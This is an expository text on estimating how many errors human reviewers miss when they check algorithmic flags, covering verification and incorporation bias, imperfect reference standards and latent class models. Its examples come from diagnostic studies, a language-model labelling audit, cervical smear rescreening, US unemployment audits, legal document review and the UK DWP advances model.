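Van Damme and colleagues designed their two-stage study for villages in eastern Zambia, where people catch the pork tapeworm. The index test was a rapid blood test with two strips, one for the adult tapeworm in the gut and one for cysticercosis, an infection in which the larvae form cysts elsewhere in the body. The researchers asked for blood and stool samples from everyone who was positive on either strip and from every fifth person who was negative on both. The laboratory staff who examined the samples didn't know the rapid test results.

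Fieldworkers used a running tally to pick every fifth negative. The team had considered a more elaborate random selection done away from the villages, but internet access was unreliable, and some people would have been hard to find by the time the results came back. With the tally, a fieldworker could ask for the samples as soon as the rapid test finished, about 20 minutes after it began.

Using a tally to pick every fifth person is *systematic* sampling. For a given order of testing, it can produce only five different samples, one for each starting point, whereas a lottery can produce any combination of people. If the starting point is random, each person has a one in five chance of being picked and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is still right on average. If counting always starts at one, the order of testing alone decides who is in the sample. Van Damme and colleagues don't mention a random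 start.

Systematic sampling is often harmless, and it can even help by spreading the sample evenly over the villages. But it can mislead if a pattern in the list matches the sampling interval. If an agency's computer assigns files to six caseworkers in turn, a sample of every eighteenth file would contain only one caseworker's files. People may also be able to predict which cases will be sampled. A fieldworker who knows that the next negative will have to give samples could choose whom to test next, and a caseworker could take more care over every eighteenth file. The usual variance formula is also only approximate for a systematic sample, because two neighbours on the list can never both be selected. An agency with a complete list of its decisions on a computer does not need to take these risks.

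The results also show that a well-drawn sample can lose many people after selection. *Evaluation of an Antibody Detecting Point of Care Test* reports that 177 people tested positive for cysticercosis and 1,072 tested negative, so the sampling rule should have selected nearly 400 people. Only 255 had complete data, and the estimated sensitivity was 35% (95% interval 14% to 63%). For the tapeworm strip, *Challenges Encountered When Evaluating an Antibody-Detecting Point-of-Care Test for Taeniosis* gives a sensitivity of 38% (interval 5% to 93%), based on 161 people. That interval is so wide partly because only 13 of the 1,254 participants tested positive, and partly because the three reference tests often disagreed. When people drop out after selection, investigators again have to assume that those missing resemble the rest.

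### Where an AI model's mistakes were

Checking a random sample of unflagged cases matters most when the flagged cases look accurate. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) audited a language model that had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. The model flagged 2,450 as remote, and about 95% of those flags were right, judged by the text of the advertisements. A researcher who checked only the flagged advertisements would have been satisfied. But employers had marked 4,787 of the jobs as remote, and the model had missed 2,637 of these, or 55%. The missed jobs made up 8% of the 33,168 unflagged advertisements.

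Farahat sorted the advertisements into ten groups by how likely the model was to flag a job of that kind. In the lowest group, 1.2% of unflagged jobs were remote according to the employer, compared with 26% in the highest. The model missed at least half of the remote jobs in every group, so the groups with the most remote jobs also had the most missed ones. If caseworkers behave in the same way, an agency should look for missed errors among the types of claim where caseworkers already overturn flags most often.

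The missed jobs were also not typical of remote jobs. They tended to have long advertisements that mentioned remote work once, in the middle or near the end, and they paid about 8% more than the remote jobs the model caught in the same group. As a result, comparing pay using the model's labels understated the gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Removing the misses, but not the false flags, fixed this. Similarly, the wrong flags that reviewers miss in a benefits office could be those in the thickest files, whose claimants may differ from the rest.

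Bad reading explains only part of the 55%. Only about 27% of the missed advertisements clearly said that the job was remote, and about half said nothing about it. The employer's box was unreliable too, since 86% of the model's apparent false flags were remote according to the text. An agency defining a missed error also has to choose which evidence to use. If the experts use only the documents the caseworker had, they measure how well the caseworker read the file. Asking the claimant for payslips as well lets them measure how often the decision was wrong, including cases in which no caseworker could have known.

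### Designing a recheck

The benefits agency could combine these precedents into a workable procedure. This relies on the experts' verdicts being right, and it would work much the same way for any office that reviews flags.

1. Wait until reviewers have made their decisions, then draw the sample from a complete list of upheld flags. If reviewers knew in advance which files the experts would see, they would take more care over those, and the sample would no longer represent the rest. The draw can still take place before the debt notices go out, so that the agency can correct any errors it finds in time.

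2. Let a computer choose the files, and save the list, the program and its random starting number. Give every type of flag some chance, including the self-employed people whose accounts take longest to examine. One recheck in a group is enough to avoid a zero, but the agency can't calculate that group's variance without at least two.

3. Record the inclusion probability of every flag on the list, including those the lottery didn't choose. If there are two rounds, a flag can enter in either. With a chance of 5% in the first round and 10% in the second, its overall chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Farahat combined the waves of the LinkedIn audit in this way. He also assumed some errors in groups where the first wave had found none, by means of the rule of three, because Neyman allocation would otherwise have sent almost no further checks there.

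4. Mix in some overturned flags and shuffle the pile. An expert who knows that a colleague upheld every file in it will expect to find them correct, and may stop looking hard if only one in twenty is wrong. If the agency adds 100 overturned flags to the 500 upheld ones, about 105 of the 600 files will contain a wrong flag. When experts recheck only a sample of the overturned flags, the agency has to estimate the 640 with the same formula and include that uncertainty in the interval.

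5. Hide the first decision, the reviewer's name and any notes that give the decision away. Farahat also hid the salaries, after first reading 200 advertisements with the salary visible. In those readings, the verdict that a job was remote rose about three times as steeply with pay as in the later blind ones. He calls the difference suggestive but not conclusive. For an agency, the equivalent would be to hide whether the claimant has complained.

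6. Recheck every file in the sample, and don't replace the difficult ones. If 20 of the 500 files can't be found and the other 480 contain 25 wrong flags, the sensitivity is 58% if all 20 were correct and 44% if all were wrong. The agency should publish both figures. Farahat likewise reports results under two assumptions about the advertisements that didn't settle the matter.

None of these steps covers the 190,000 claims that the program never flagged, which need a separate sample with its own inclusion probabilities. Suppose experts examine a random 500 of these claims and find five overpayments. They would estimate that the program missed 1,900 overpayments, with a 95% interval of roughly 600 to 4,400.

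Screening programmes for tuberculosis have the same gap when software reads chest X-rays and only people with a suspicious image go on to a sputum test. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) points out that programmes which rarely test the people the software clears can't show that a clear result is safe. It recommends testing either everyone or a sample in which each person's chance of selection is known. In a survey in Lesotho, the estimated prevalence of tuberculosis ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on what the analysts assumed about untested people.

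## When the recheck is itself unreliable

The experts reopen a random sample of the upheld flags, but the corrections so far also assume that the experts' verdicts are correct. That is a reasonable approximation for a biopsy, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself, but an expert who rechecks a flag usually forms a second opinion from the same documents the first reviewer read.

Second opinions can differ considerably. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) describes two specialists who disagreed about 22% of the teeth when they read 1,717 dental X-rays for signs of inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. Even if they had agreed on every tooth, they could both have missed disease that the X-rays didn't show. In a study of human cadavers that used tissue samples to establish the truth, a single digital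 X-ray detected 27% of the disease, compared with 89% for a three-dimensional scan.

### Correcting for the experts' own errors

Like the reviewers, the experts have a sensitivity and a specificity. Let c be the share of wrong flags that they recognise as wrong (their sensitivity), and let f be the share of correct flags that they condemn by mistake (one minus their specificity). If p is the true share of wrong flags in a pile, then on average

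observed share = c × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (observed share − f)/(c − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. Researchers who use one language model to grade another's answers now apply the same formula, for example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

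The benefits agency's experts judged 5% of the 500 sampled upheld flags to be wrong. If they recognise only 70% of missed errors and never judge a correct flag to be wrong, the true share is 5%/0.70, or 7.1%. That means 657 missed errors instead of 460. If they also judge 2% of correct flags to be wrong, the true share is (5% − 2%)/(70% − 2%), or 4.4%, and the number of missed errors falls to about 406.

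| Missed errors the experts recognise (c) | Correct flags they condemn (f) | Estimated missed errors | Reviewers' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 460 | 58% |
| 70% | 0% | 657 | 49% |
| 70% | 1% | 533 | 55% |
| 70% | 2% | 406 | 61% |
| 70% | 5% | 0 | 100% |

False alarms have a large effect because correct flags far outnumber wrong ones. If there are 406 missed errors, a sample of 500 contains about 22 wrong flags and 478 correct ones. The experts recognise 15 of the 22 and wrongly reject 10 of the 478, so 10 of the 25 errors they report are false alarms. Raising f by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about 125 missed errors, while lowering c from 70% to 69% raises it by only about 10. If f is 5%, false alarms alone would explain all 25 reported errors.

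The table assumes that the experts were right about the overturned flags. They judged 80% of those flags to be wrong, so they can't have missed 30% of the wrong ones, because the true share would then be 80%/0.70, which is more than 100%. They could well miss a larger share of the wrong flags among those upheld, where a reviewer has already overlooked every error.

Dividing by c − f also magnifies the uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result by Lang and Reiczigel that the variance is proportional to 1/(c − f)². With c at 70% and f at 2%, the division makes the margin of error for the missed errors about one and a half times as wide, even if the agency knows both rates exactly.

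It probably won't know them exactly. Suppose it gives the experts 200 flags that it knows to be correct, and they judge four to be wrong. The estimate of f is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. With c fixed at 70%, the number of missed errors could then be anywhere from zero to 600.

### Different checks for positives and negatives

In *differential verification*, the kind of recheck depends on the test result. For example, experts might examine every overturned flag in full while a supervisor skims the upheld ones. Suppose the supervisor recognises 40% of missed errors and raises no false alarms. The supervisor would find 10 of the 25 wrong flags in the sample, so the reviewers' sensitivity would appear to be 78% instead of 58%.

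In general, a weaker check for negatives can bias sensitivity and specificity in either direction, as *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* says, although *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that it inflates both. For example, if the supervisor also marked 4% of correct flags as errors, the sample would appear to contain 29 missed errors, and the apparent sensitivity would be 55%.

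The two checks may also measure different things. de Groot and colleagues give the example of appendicitis, in which a laboratory examination of the appendix can find a few inflamed cells, while follow-up shows whether the patient recovers without surgery. An agency has a similar mismatch if it asks experts whether overturned flags were wrong but treats an upheld flag as correct when nobody complains within a year.

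El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, examined this problem in breast cancer diagnosis. The index test uses a thin needle to draw cells from a lump. The preferred reference standard is histology, the examination of a tissue sample, but many patients with a negative needle test had about 18 months of follow-up imaging instead. Leaving aside unclear and unusable needle tests, the results for 1,613 tumours were:

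| Needle test | Histology: cancer | Histology: no cancer | Follow-up: cancer | Follow-up: no cancer | Lost to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 803 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 26 |
| Negative | 24 | 115 | 1 | 471 | 160 |

If follow-up is as good as histology, the needle test detected 815 of 840 cancers, a sensitivity of 97%. El Chamieh and colleagues counted only histology as a recheck and applied the Begg–Greenes correction. Of the 139 negatives with histology, 24 (17%) had cancer. Applying that rate to all 771 negatives gives about 133 cancers and a sensitivity of 86%. Multiple imputation gave 87%, and a Bayesian method gave 85.5% or 87.5% relative to histology, depending on how it treated the tumours lost to follow-up.

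The corrected figures agree, but they are probably too low. If 17% of the 472 negatives in follow-up had cancer, there were about 82 cancers among them, and follow-up found one. El Chamieh and colleagues assumed that follow-up detects about 85% of cancers, so it is unlikely to have missed the other 81. It is more likely that doctors ordered histology for the negative tumours that worried them most. The imputation model included age and imaging results, but the researchers had no access to physical examination findings, which could have influenced the doctors' choice. The true sensitivity may therefore be closer to 97% than to 86%.

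de Groot and colleagues advise investigators to report accuracy separately for each reference standard. They reanalysed a study of a physical test for elbow fractures, in which patients with a positive result were supposed to get an X-ray and the others a telephone call after 7 to 10 days. Against the study's plan, 181 patients with a negative result also had an X-ray. A correction based on these patients put the negative predictive value below the 97% that doctors wanted before they relied on the test to rule out a fracture.

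### Experts who see the first decision

*Incorporation bias* arises when the result of the index test becomes part of the reference standard. At the agency, this happens if the expert reads the reviewer's reasons and gives them weight in the verdict. The algorithm's score has a similar effect on upheld flags, because the algorithm and the reviewer agree on all of them.

Suppose the agency's experts would judge every file correctly on their own but defer to the reviewer in 40% of the cases where they would otherwise disagree. They would report 15 missed errors in the sample instead of 25. They would also endorse 64 of the 160 mistaken overrides, so 704 of the overturned flags would count as wrong. The reviewers' apparent sensitivity would rise from 58% to 72%.

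In routine breast screening in England, two readers examine each woman's X-rays. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that UK reporting systems let the second reader look up the first reader's opinion. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.12 million women from a trial in which some second readers could see the first decision and others could not. When the first reader recalled a woman for more tests, a second reader who could see that decision was more likely to recall her too.

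Hiding the first reader's decision from the second lowered the odds of recall by only about 8%, with no clear change in the number of cancers detected. But when a second reader goes along with the first, this also removes the disagreement that would have sent the case to a third reader.

AI output can have a stronger influence. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes an experiment in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI. Among scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked alone, but 23% when they saw the AI's output. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

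A false alarm from the AI corresponds to a wrong flag. If the agency's experts recognised 63% of missed errors without the score and 23% with it, the score would raise the reviewers' apparent sensitivity from 69% to 86%.

Experience doesn't always protect reviewers from being misled by a wrong suggestion. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

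Another experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* from 2025, found a smaller loss. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. An agency may therefore have good reason to show the score to its reviewers, but it should hide the score from the experts who measure the reviewers' errors. The agency could also mix some unflagged claims into the pile, since the experts would otherwise know that every file in it was flagged.

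### Errors that reviewers and experts share

Hiding the first decision from the expert doesn't help when the reviewer and the expert independently make the same mistake. A claimant's employer may have reported a bonus under the wrong month, with nothing in the file to show it. Both will then uphold the flag, and the agency will record the decision as correct.

Let c₁ be the share of wrong flags that experts recognise among those the reviewers overturned, and c₀ the share they recognise among those the reviewers upheld. If the experts raise no false alarms, then

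apparent odds of sensitivity = (c₁/c₀) × true odds

This has the same form as the bias from selective checking, with the experts' recognition rates in place of the recheck rates. If the experts are equally good at recognising both kinds of error, the ratio of their rates is 1 and their misses cancel out. But suppose they recognise 95% of the wrong flags the reviewers caught and only 50% of those the reviewers missed. If the reviewers actually missed 460 errors, the experts' verdicts would imply 608 caught and 230 missed, a sensitivity of 73% instead of 58%.

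*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example with a stronger effect. The index test detects 80% of infections, and the reference test detects 50% and has no false alarms. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the index test's apparent sensitivity is the true 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people, its apparent sensitivity is 96%. By the formula, the reference test then detects 60% of the infections that the index test found and 10% of those it missed, so the apparent odds of detection are 24, six times the true odds of 4.

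Even when the index test and the recheck share errors, the index test can appear less sensitive than it is, because the recheck's false alarms can outweigh the shared errors. In *Effect of dependent errors*, Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) considered two tests that each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and moderately related errors. The apparent sensitivity was too high when the disease was common but too low when it was rare. If the agency's experts also wrongly judged 2% of correct flags to be errors, they would add about 175 false errors to the 230 real ones they found among the upheld flags. The apparent sensitivity would then be 60%, which is close to the true value only because two large mistakes nearly cancel.

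Alkhattab and Bokhary found that the test and the reference standard often depend on the same evidence. Of the 44 dental AI studies they examined, 33 compared the AI with a human reading of the same image, and one didn't report its reference standard. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% in a study that compared it with people who read the same X-rays, and 47.9% in another that compared it with specialists who read a separate three-dimensional scan. The two studies also differed in size, patients and design, so the reference standard may not explain the whole gap.

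Alkhattab and Bokhary conclude that readers need information the AI didn't have. For an agency, that could mean getting wage records directly from employers. Test files with known answers are less helpful here, because the experts' success on them may overstate how well they recognise errors a reviewer has already missed. Algebraic corrections have a similar limit. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three that use a known sensitivity and specificity for the reference standard, all of which assume that the reference standard's errors are unrelated to those of the index test.

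### Panels and repeat ratings

A panel of experts is a common substitute for a perfect reference standard. Suppose three experts vote on each file, and each recognises 70% of missed errors and wrongly marks 2% of correct flags as errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority recognises 78% of missed errors and wrongly marks only about 0.1% of correct flags. The panel therefore nearly eliminates false alarms, which are the more damaging mistake when missed errors are rare, but it finds only slightly more errors than a single expert. If the file contains no sign of the error, adding readers won't help. The experts should vote before they discuss a file, or they may follow whoever speaks first.

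A cheaper option is to have a second expert re-examine only the files whose flags the first one judged wrong. If the agency counts a flag as wrong only when both experts judge it wrong, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.04%. The recognition rate also falls, to 49%, so the agency still needs the formula to avoid undercounting.

Repeat ratings, in which two experts judge the same files separately, show how consistent their verdicts are. With 22 wrong flags in a sample of 500, the two experts in this example would agree on 94% of the files. However, they would both condemn only about 11 files and disagree about another 28, mostly because of false alarms.

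The agency can't calculate the experts' accuracy from these counts, even if it assumes that the two are equally good. The ratings supply two numbers, how many files both experts fault and how many they disagree on, but the agency has three unknowns (p, c and f). A third expert would supply another number, provided the experts' mistakes are unrelated.

### Latent class models

A *latent class model* generalises this idea. It treats the truth as an unobserved category and estimates the accuracy of several tests from how often they agree. With three raters A, B and C, the chance that all of them condemn a flag is

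p × c_A × c_B × c_C + (1 − p) × f_A × f_B × f_C

Each of the other seven patterns of verdicts has a similar equation. Seven of the eight proportions can vary freely, which is just enough to estimate p and the six error rates. The multiplication is valid only if the raters' mistakes are unrelated among cases with the same true status. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, point out that with three tests the data can't show whether they are. The model attributes all the agreement between tests to their accuracy, so it will usually overestimate that accuracy if the tests share mistakes.

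Pepe and Janes tried the model on three hearing tests for which they also knew the truth:

| | Sensitivity: model | Sensitivity: true | Specificity: model | Specificity: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 84% | 66% | 87% | 60% |
| Test 2 | 76% | 63% | 87% | 64% |
| Test 3 | 90% | 75% | 69% | 46% |

The model also estimated that 54% of cases had impaired hearing, when the true share was 42%.

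The errors can be larger when people have the same reason to get each answer wrong. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three different ways. A latent class model estimated that only 2% of those with a D or an F failed to admit it when asked the first question. University records put the figure at 26%. Graduates who had forgotten or concealed a bad grade tended to do so each time, and the model counted their consistent wrong answers as correct.

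Spencer also discusses Gastwirth and Sinclair's latent class analysis of 411 American trials for burglary and car theft, in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges would have acquitted 1%. They also estimated that judges would have convicted none of the innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage points. The judge and jury heard the same evidence, so misleading testimony could have deceived both.

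At the benefits agency, suppose that 400 of the 1,100 wrong flags look exactly like correct ones in the file. Reviewers overturn about 7 of these by accident, and 633 of the other 700. A latent class model based on the reviewer and two experts would classify the 400 as correct flags and estimate the reviewers' sensitivity at about 90% instead of 58%. The model could fit the data perfectly, because none of the raters can distinguish those 400 flags from correct ones.

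With four or more tests, analysts can check whether a model that assumes independent errors fits the data, but the checks are often misleading. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, of which only the first two shared errors. The most common check identified the right pair in 12% of datasets and wrongly flagged the other two tests in 65%. The model tended to reproduce the first pair's high agreement by overestimating the accuracy of both tests, so the poor fit appeared elsewhere. It overstated their sensitivities by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true values only about 18% of the time.

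Newer models allow for shared errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that these models did substantially better than the independent model when the analyst knew which tests were related. When the analyst didn't know, a version that considers every possible pair performed reasonably well if the tests shared errors only among diseased people or only among healthy ones. With more complex patterns, the calculation often failed to converge. An agency may well face such a pattern, because experts who read the same file can share false alarms as well as misses.

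## Programmes that already recheck accepted decisions

Some organisations already recheck decisions that nobody has contested. American laboratories recheck cervical smears, which are slides of cells that a screener examines under a microscope for cancer and its early signs. Section 493.1274 of the US federal regulations requires a laboratory to review slides from at least 10% of the cases its screeners have called negative. Federal guidelines add that screeners should not know which slides the laboratory will choose, so they have no reason to take more care over some than others. The laboratory must finish the review before it reports those patients' results, so it can correct a misreading before the patient gets a wrong result.

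A supervisor or an experienced colleague rereads the negative slides. This is a close precedent for an office that reviews flags, because the index test is a person's judgement. The screener corresponds to the caseworker, and a negative slide corresponds to an upheld flag.

### From rescreened slides to an error rate

The rule is meant to detect errors, and a laboratory can follow it without estimating how many it misses. To estimate that, it would need to know each slide's chance of being selected. The guidelines call for random negative cases that include, when possible, patients with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer. New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed a similar standard, which it called "targeted re-examination" even though the cases had to be "randomly selected from the total caseload". A laboratory can both sample at random and target high-risk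 patients, but only if it draws from two separate groups and records the chance of selection in each.

A laboratory might have 10,000 negative slides, 1,000 of them from high-risk patients. It rescreens 500 of the high-risk slides and finds 20 that its screeners misread, then rescreens 500 of the others and finds 5. Pooling the results would suggest 250 errors among all the negatives. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's size gives 40 errors among the high-risk slides and 90 among the others, or 130 in total. If a supervisor had picked out the risky slides by eye and kept no list of them, the laboratory couldn't calculate this weighted estimate afterwards.

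The second reading also has weaknesses. Every slide in the pile was read as negative the first time, so the second reader knows the first verdict unless the laboratory mixes in other slides. Both readers look at the same slide, so neither can find abnormal cells that never reached it. The regulations require laboratories to compare reports of serious abnormalities with the tissue report if they have one. A laboratory that combined the two kinds of check into a single sensitivity estimate would therefore have differential verification, with a stronger reference standard for its positives than for its negatives.

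The guidelines also exempt some one-person laboratories from the 10% review. These laboratories may have nobody else to do it, but the exemption means their screeners' negatives have no chance of being rechecked.

### Unemployment claims that a state refused

The US unemployment insurance system rechecks refusals with more evidence than the first decision-maker had. Under the Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme, states draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent state investigators audit them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2023). The programme is still running, and the department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets out how states should complete their 2025 samples.

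*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) describes the sample of denials, which has three parts, one for each reason a state can give. A *monetary* denial means the worker earned too little or worked too few hours in the qualifying period. A *separation* denial concerns how the job ended, for example if the worker quit without good cause. A *nonseparation* denial covers everything else, such as not looking for work. Each state is supposed to supply at least 150 cases of each kind a year. Investigators read the file, interview people again and collect new information.

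In 2023, 11.26% of monetary denials were improper, meaning the worker was entitled to benefits on the law and the facts. The figure was 17.68% in 2020 and 8.54% in 2022. Like the 5% of upheld flags that the benefits agency's experts found to be wrong, it measures the share of refusals that were mistaken, not the share of entitled workers whom the states refused.

Because every state has roughly the same sample size, cases from different states need very different weights. In O'Rourke's figures, 134 Californian cases represent about 157,000 monetary denials, so each counts as nearly 1,200. In Georgia, 146 cases represent about 14,000, so each counts as 98. Pooling the cases without weights would give Georgia more influence on the national rate than California, which issued eleven times as many denials. A single state's rate is also imprecise. California's was 25.58%, but with only 134 cases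 the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

The national data also show what investigators would have found if they had looked only at files the states had already reopened. States had recalculated about a third of the monetary denials before the investigation. Of these, 22% were improper, compared with 6% of the denials they had not recalculated. An improper denial was therefore about 2.2 times as likely as a proper one to have been recalculated (the selection ratio, k). A state that applied the 22% to all its denials would have reported roughly twice the true error rate, while one that assumed the other denials were proper would have missed more than a third of the improper denials, about 60,000 nationally.

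O'Rourke suggests that the recalculated claims were harder, with incomplete or disputed wage records. Some recalculations are also routine, since many states must try a different earnings period if a worker doesn't qualify under the usual one. So the 2.2 figure doesn't apply to appeals or complaints, but it comes from a random sample of real decisions, which most offices don't have.

The programme separates wrong decisions from faulty procedure. Investigators found some error in 97.45% of California's monetary denials, but most of these workers would have been refused anyway. Nearly three-quarters of the errors were failures to handle the alternative earnings period properly in cases where the denial was still correct. An office that counted every procedural error as a wrong decision would conclude that its reviewers got almost every case wrong. The programme also publishes an adjusted rate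 that excludes improper denials the agency or an appeal had corrected before the investigation.

Some bias remains because the investigators know that the state refused the claim, and why. They also examine only the type of ground on which the state refused it, so a worker wrongly refused on one ground may have been ineligible on another. Sampling can also fail. A specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor, for an imaginary state, includes a note that its rates apply to less than the full population because the state drew no sample for four weeks. Denials from those weeks could not be selected, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

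Improper denials can happen because employers send in wrong wage records or workers misunderstand questions, not only because the person deciding the claim made a mistake. In Georgia, incorrect wages accounted for 98% of the errors in monetary denials. A careful official who read everything in the file would have made many of the same mistakes. The improper denial rate therefore measures errors across the whole process, from the employer's payroll to the refusal letter.

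### Documents that lawyers leave unread

Lawyers in American lawsuits often have to hand over every relevant document in collections far too large to read. In *technology-assisted review*, software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and people read those near the top. The rest form the discard pile, or "null set". Lawyers can check this pile by reading a random sample, which is called an *elusion test*. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is relevant. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, defines the null set as all documents not slated for production or human review.

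A review can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. Its lawyers read the top 20,000 and mark 5,000 as relevant. They then sample 1,000 of the 80,000 unread documents and find five relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.5%. That implies 400 relevant documents among the unread documents, so the company appears to have found 5,000 out of 5,400, or 93%. Lawyers call this share *recall*, which is the same as sensitivity. If the lawyers had marked only 200 documents as relevant, the elusion rate could still be 0.5%, but recall would be 200 out of 600, or 33%.

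Even the 93% is probably too high, because it is calculated as if the lawyers judged every document they read correctly. They rejected 15,000 of those documents. If a tenth of those rejections were mistakes, the company missed another 1,500 relevant documents, and recall falls to 72%. The elusion test can't detect these mistakes, because it samples only unread documents. ACEDS warns elsewhere that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant and those they rejected.

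An elusion test belongs to the first of the two layers described at the start, because the unread documents correspond to the claims that the benefits agency's program never flagged.

Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a manual for widely sold legal software, describes two tests that lawyers can choose between. "Elusion Only" samples uncoded documents below the software's cut-off, while "Elusion with Recall" samples all documents, whatever their rank or coding. The manual recommends the broader test to anyone who is unsure which to use, and adds that near the end of a review it takes about the same effort, because reviewers have already coded most of the high-ranking documents in the sample. But the test saves that effort by treating the first reviewer's coding as correct. To measure reviewers' errors, someone else would have to code those documents again without seeing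 the first code.

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) tested a commercial provider's tool against a rival method and found that the elusion test the provider recommended gave inconsistent and improbably high estimates of recall. The test remains in use partly because the alternative, a random sample of the whole collection, is expensive. ACEDS points out that this sample has to be very large when relevant documents are rare. If one document in 200 is relevant, a sample of 1,000 contains about five relevant documents, far too few to estimate recall.

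The party that must hand over the documents normally reads the sample itself, and it has an incentive not to find relevant documents in the discard pile, since they mean more work and perhaps evidence that hurts its case. If the whole sample comes from below the cut-off, the readers may also know that the software gave every document in it a low score. In 2023, a US court ordered one company to test the documents that its search terms had not matched, but the company was to read the sample itself.

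No recognised body had set standards for such tests when Grossman surveyed the field in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (January 2021). The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for ESI* (2023) has since proposed some. It treats the validation of "exclusionary steps", such as search terms, separately from that of the review process.

### Low-risk requests that staff review anyway

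The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has built random selection into a live fraud model. Claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A machine-learning model scores the requests, and staff decide whether to pay those it rates as high-risk. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that staff also receive a random sample of low-risk requests, to monitor false negatives and guard against confirmation bias. Staff see no risk rating and aren't told that the model referred the request.

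This blinding is better than in the laboratory rule or the unemployment programme, but DWP uses it to test the model rather than the staff. A "negative" is a request that the model passed, and the employee's decision is the reference standard. DWP counts a high-risk request as correctly referred if the employee refuses to pay it. No expert checks whether the refusal was right, or whether the employee approved a fraudulent request.

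The assessment reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective as random selection in 2024–25. This ratio is the share of high-risk requests that staff judged fraudulent, divided by the share judged fraudulent in a control sample that combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". The assessment gives no error rate for low-risk requests.

That phrase is ambiguous. If half the control sample were high-risk and DWP used no weights, the ratio could never exceed 2, even if every low-risk request were honest. The 2.9 therefore implies either that DWP weighted the two halves or that it drew the same percentage of each group. In both cases, the control sample represents all the requests the model scored, and Bayes' theorem gives a simple result:

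share of fraud that the model flags = 2.9 × share of requests that it rates high-risk

If the model rates 2% of requests as high-risk, it flags about 6% of the fraud that staff would recognise, rising to 29% if it rates 10% as high-risk. A model that is "three times better than chance" could therefore miss nearly all the fraud or less than half of it, depending on how often it raises a flag, and that figure is missing. The transparency record that shares the assessment's title, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds the frequency and scale of the model's use on the ground that disclosure could hamper the fight against crime. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields with redactions in the record.

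The number of requests rejected gives a rough idea of how much fraud the model and the staff stop together. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told Parliament in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that staff had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests in three years. Trendall compares the annual figure, about 2,300, with the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. If 1% of requests were fraudulent, the model and the staff would be stopping about one fraudulent request in six, and if 5% were, about one in thirty. Schofield writes that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the true percentage and infers it from wider fraud statistics. The control sample could help to measure it, provided that the staff's decisions were reliable. DWP sent the committee a further letter about the model's effectiveness in July 2026.

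The benefits agency example shows how much that proviso matters. Suppose the agency added the earlier sample of 500 random unflagged claims, five of them real overpayments, to its caseworkers' piles as if the program had flagged them. The caseworkers recognise the five and correctly clear 450 of the others, but they let the flag stand on the remaining 45 because they are used to finding that the program was right. The agency would count 50 overpayments in 500 and conclude that its program had missed 19,000 among the 190,000 unflagged claims, when the true number is about 1,900.

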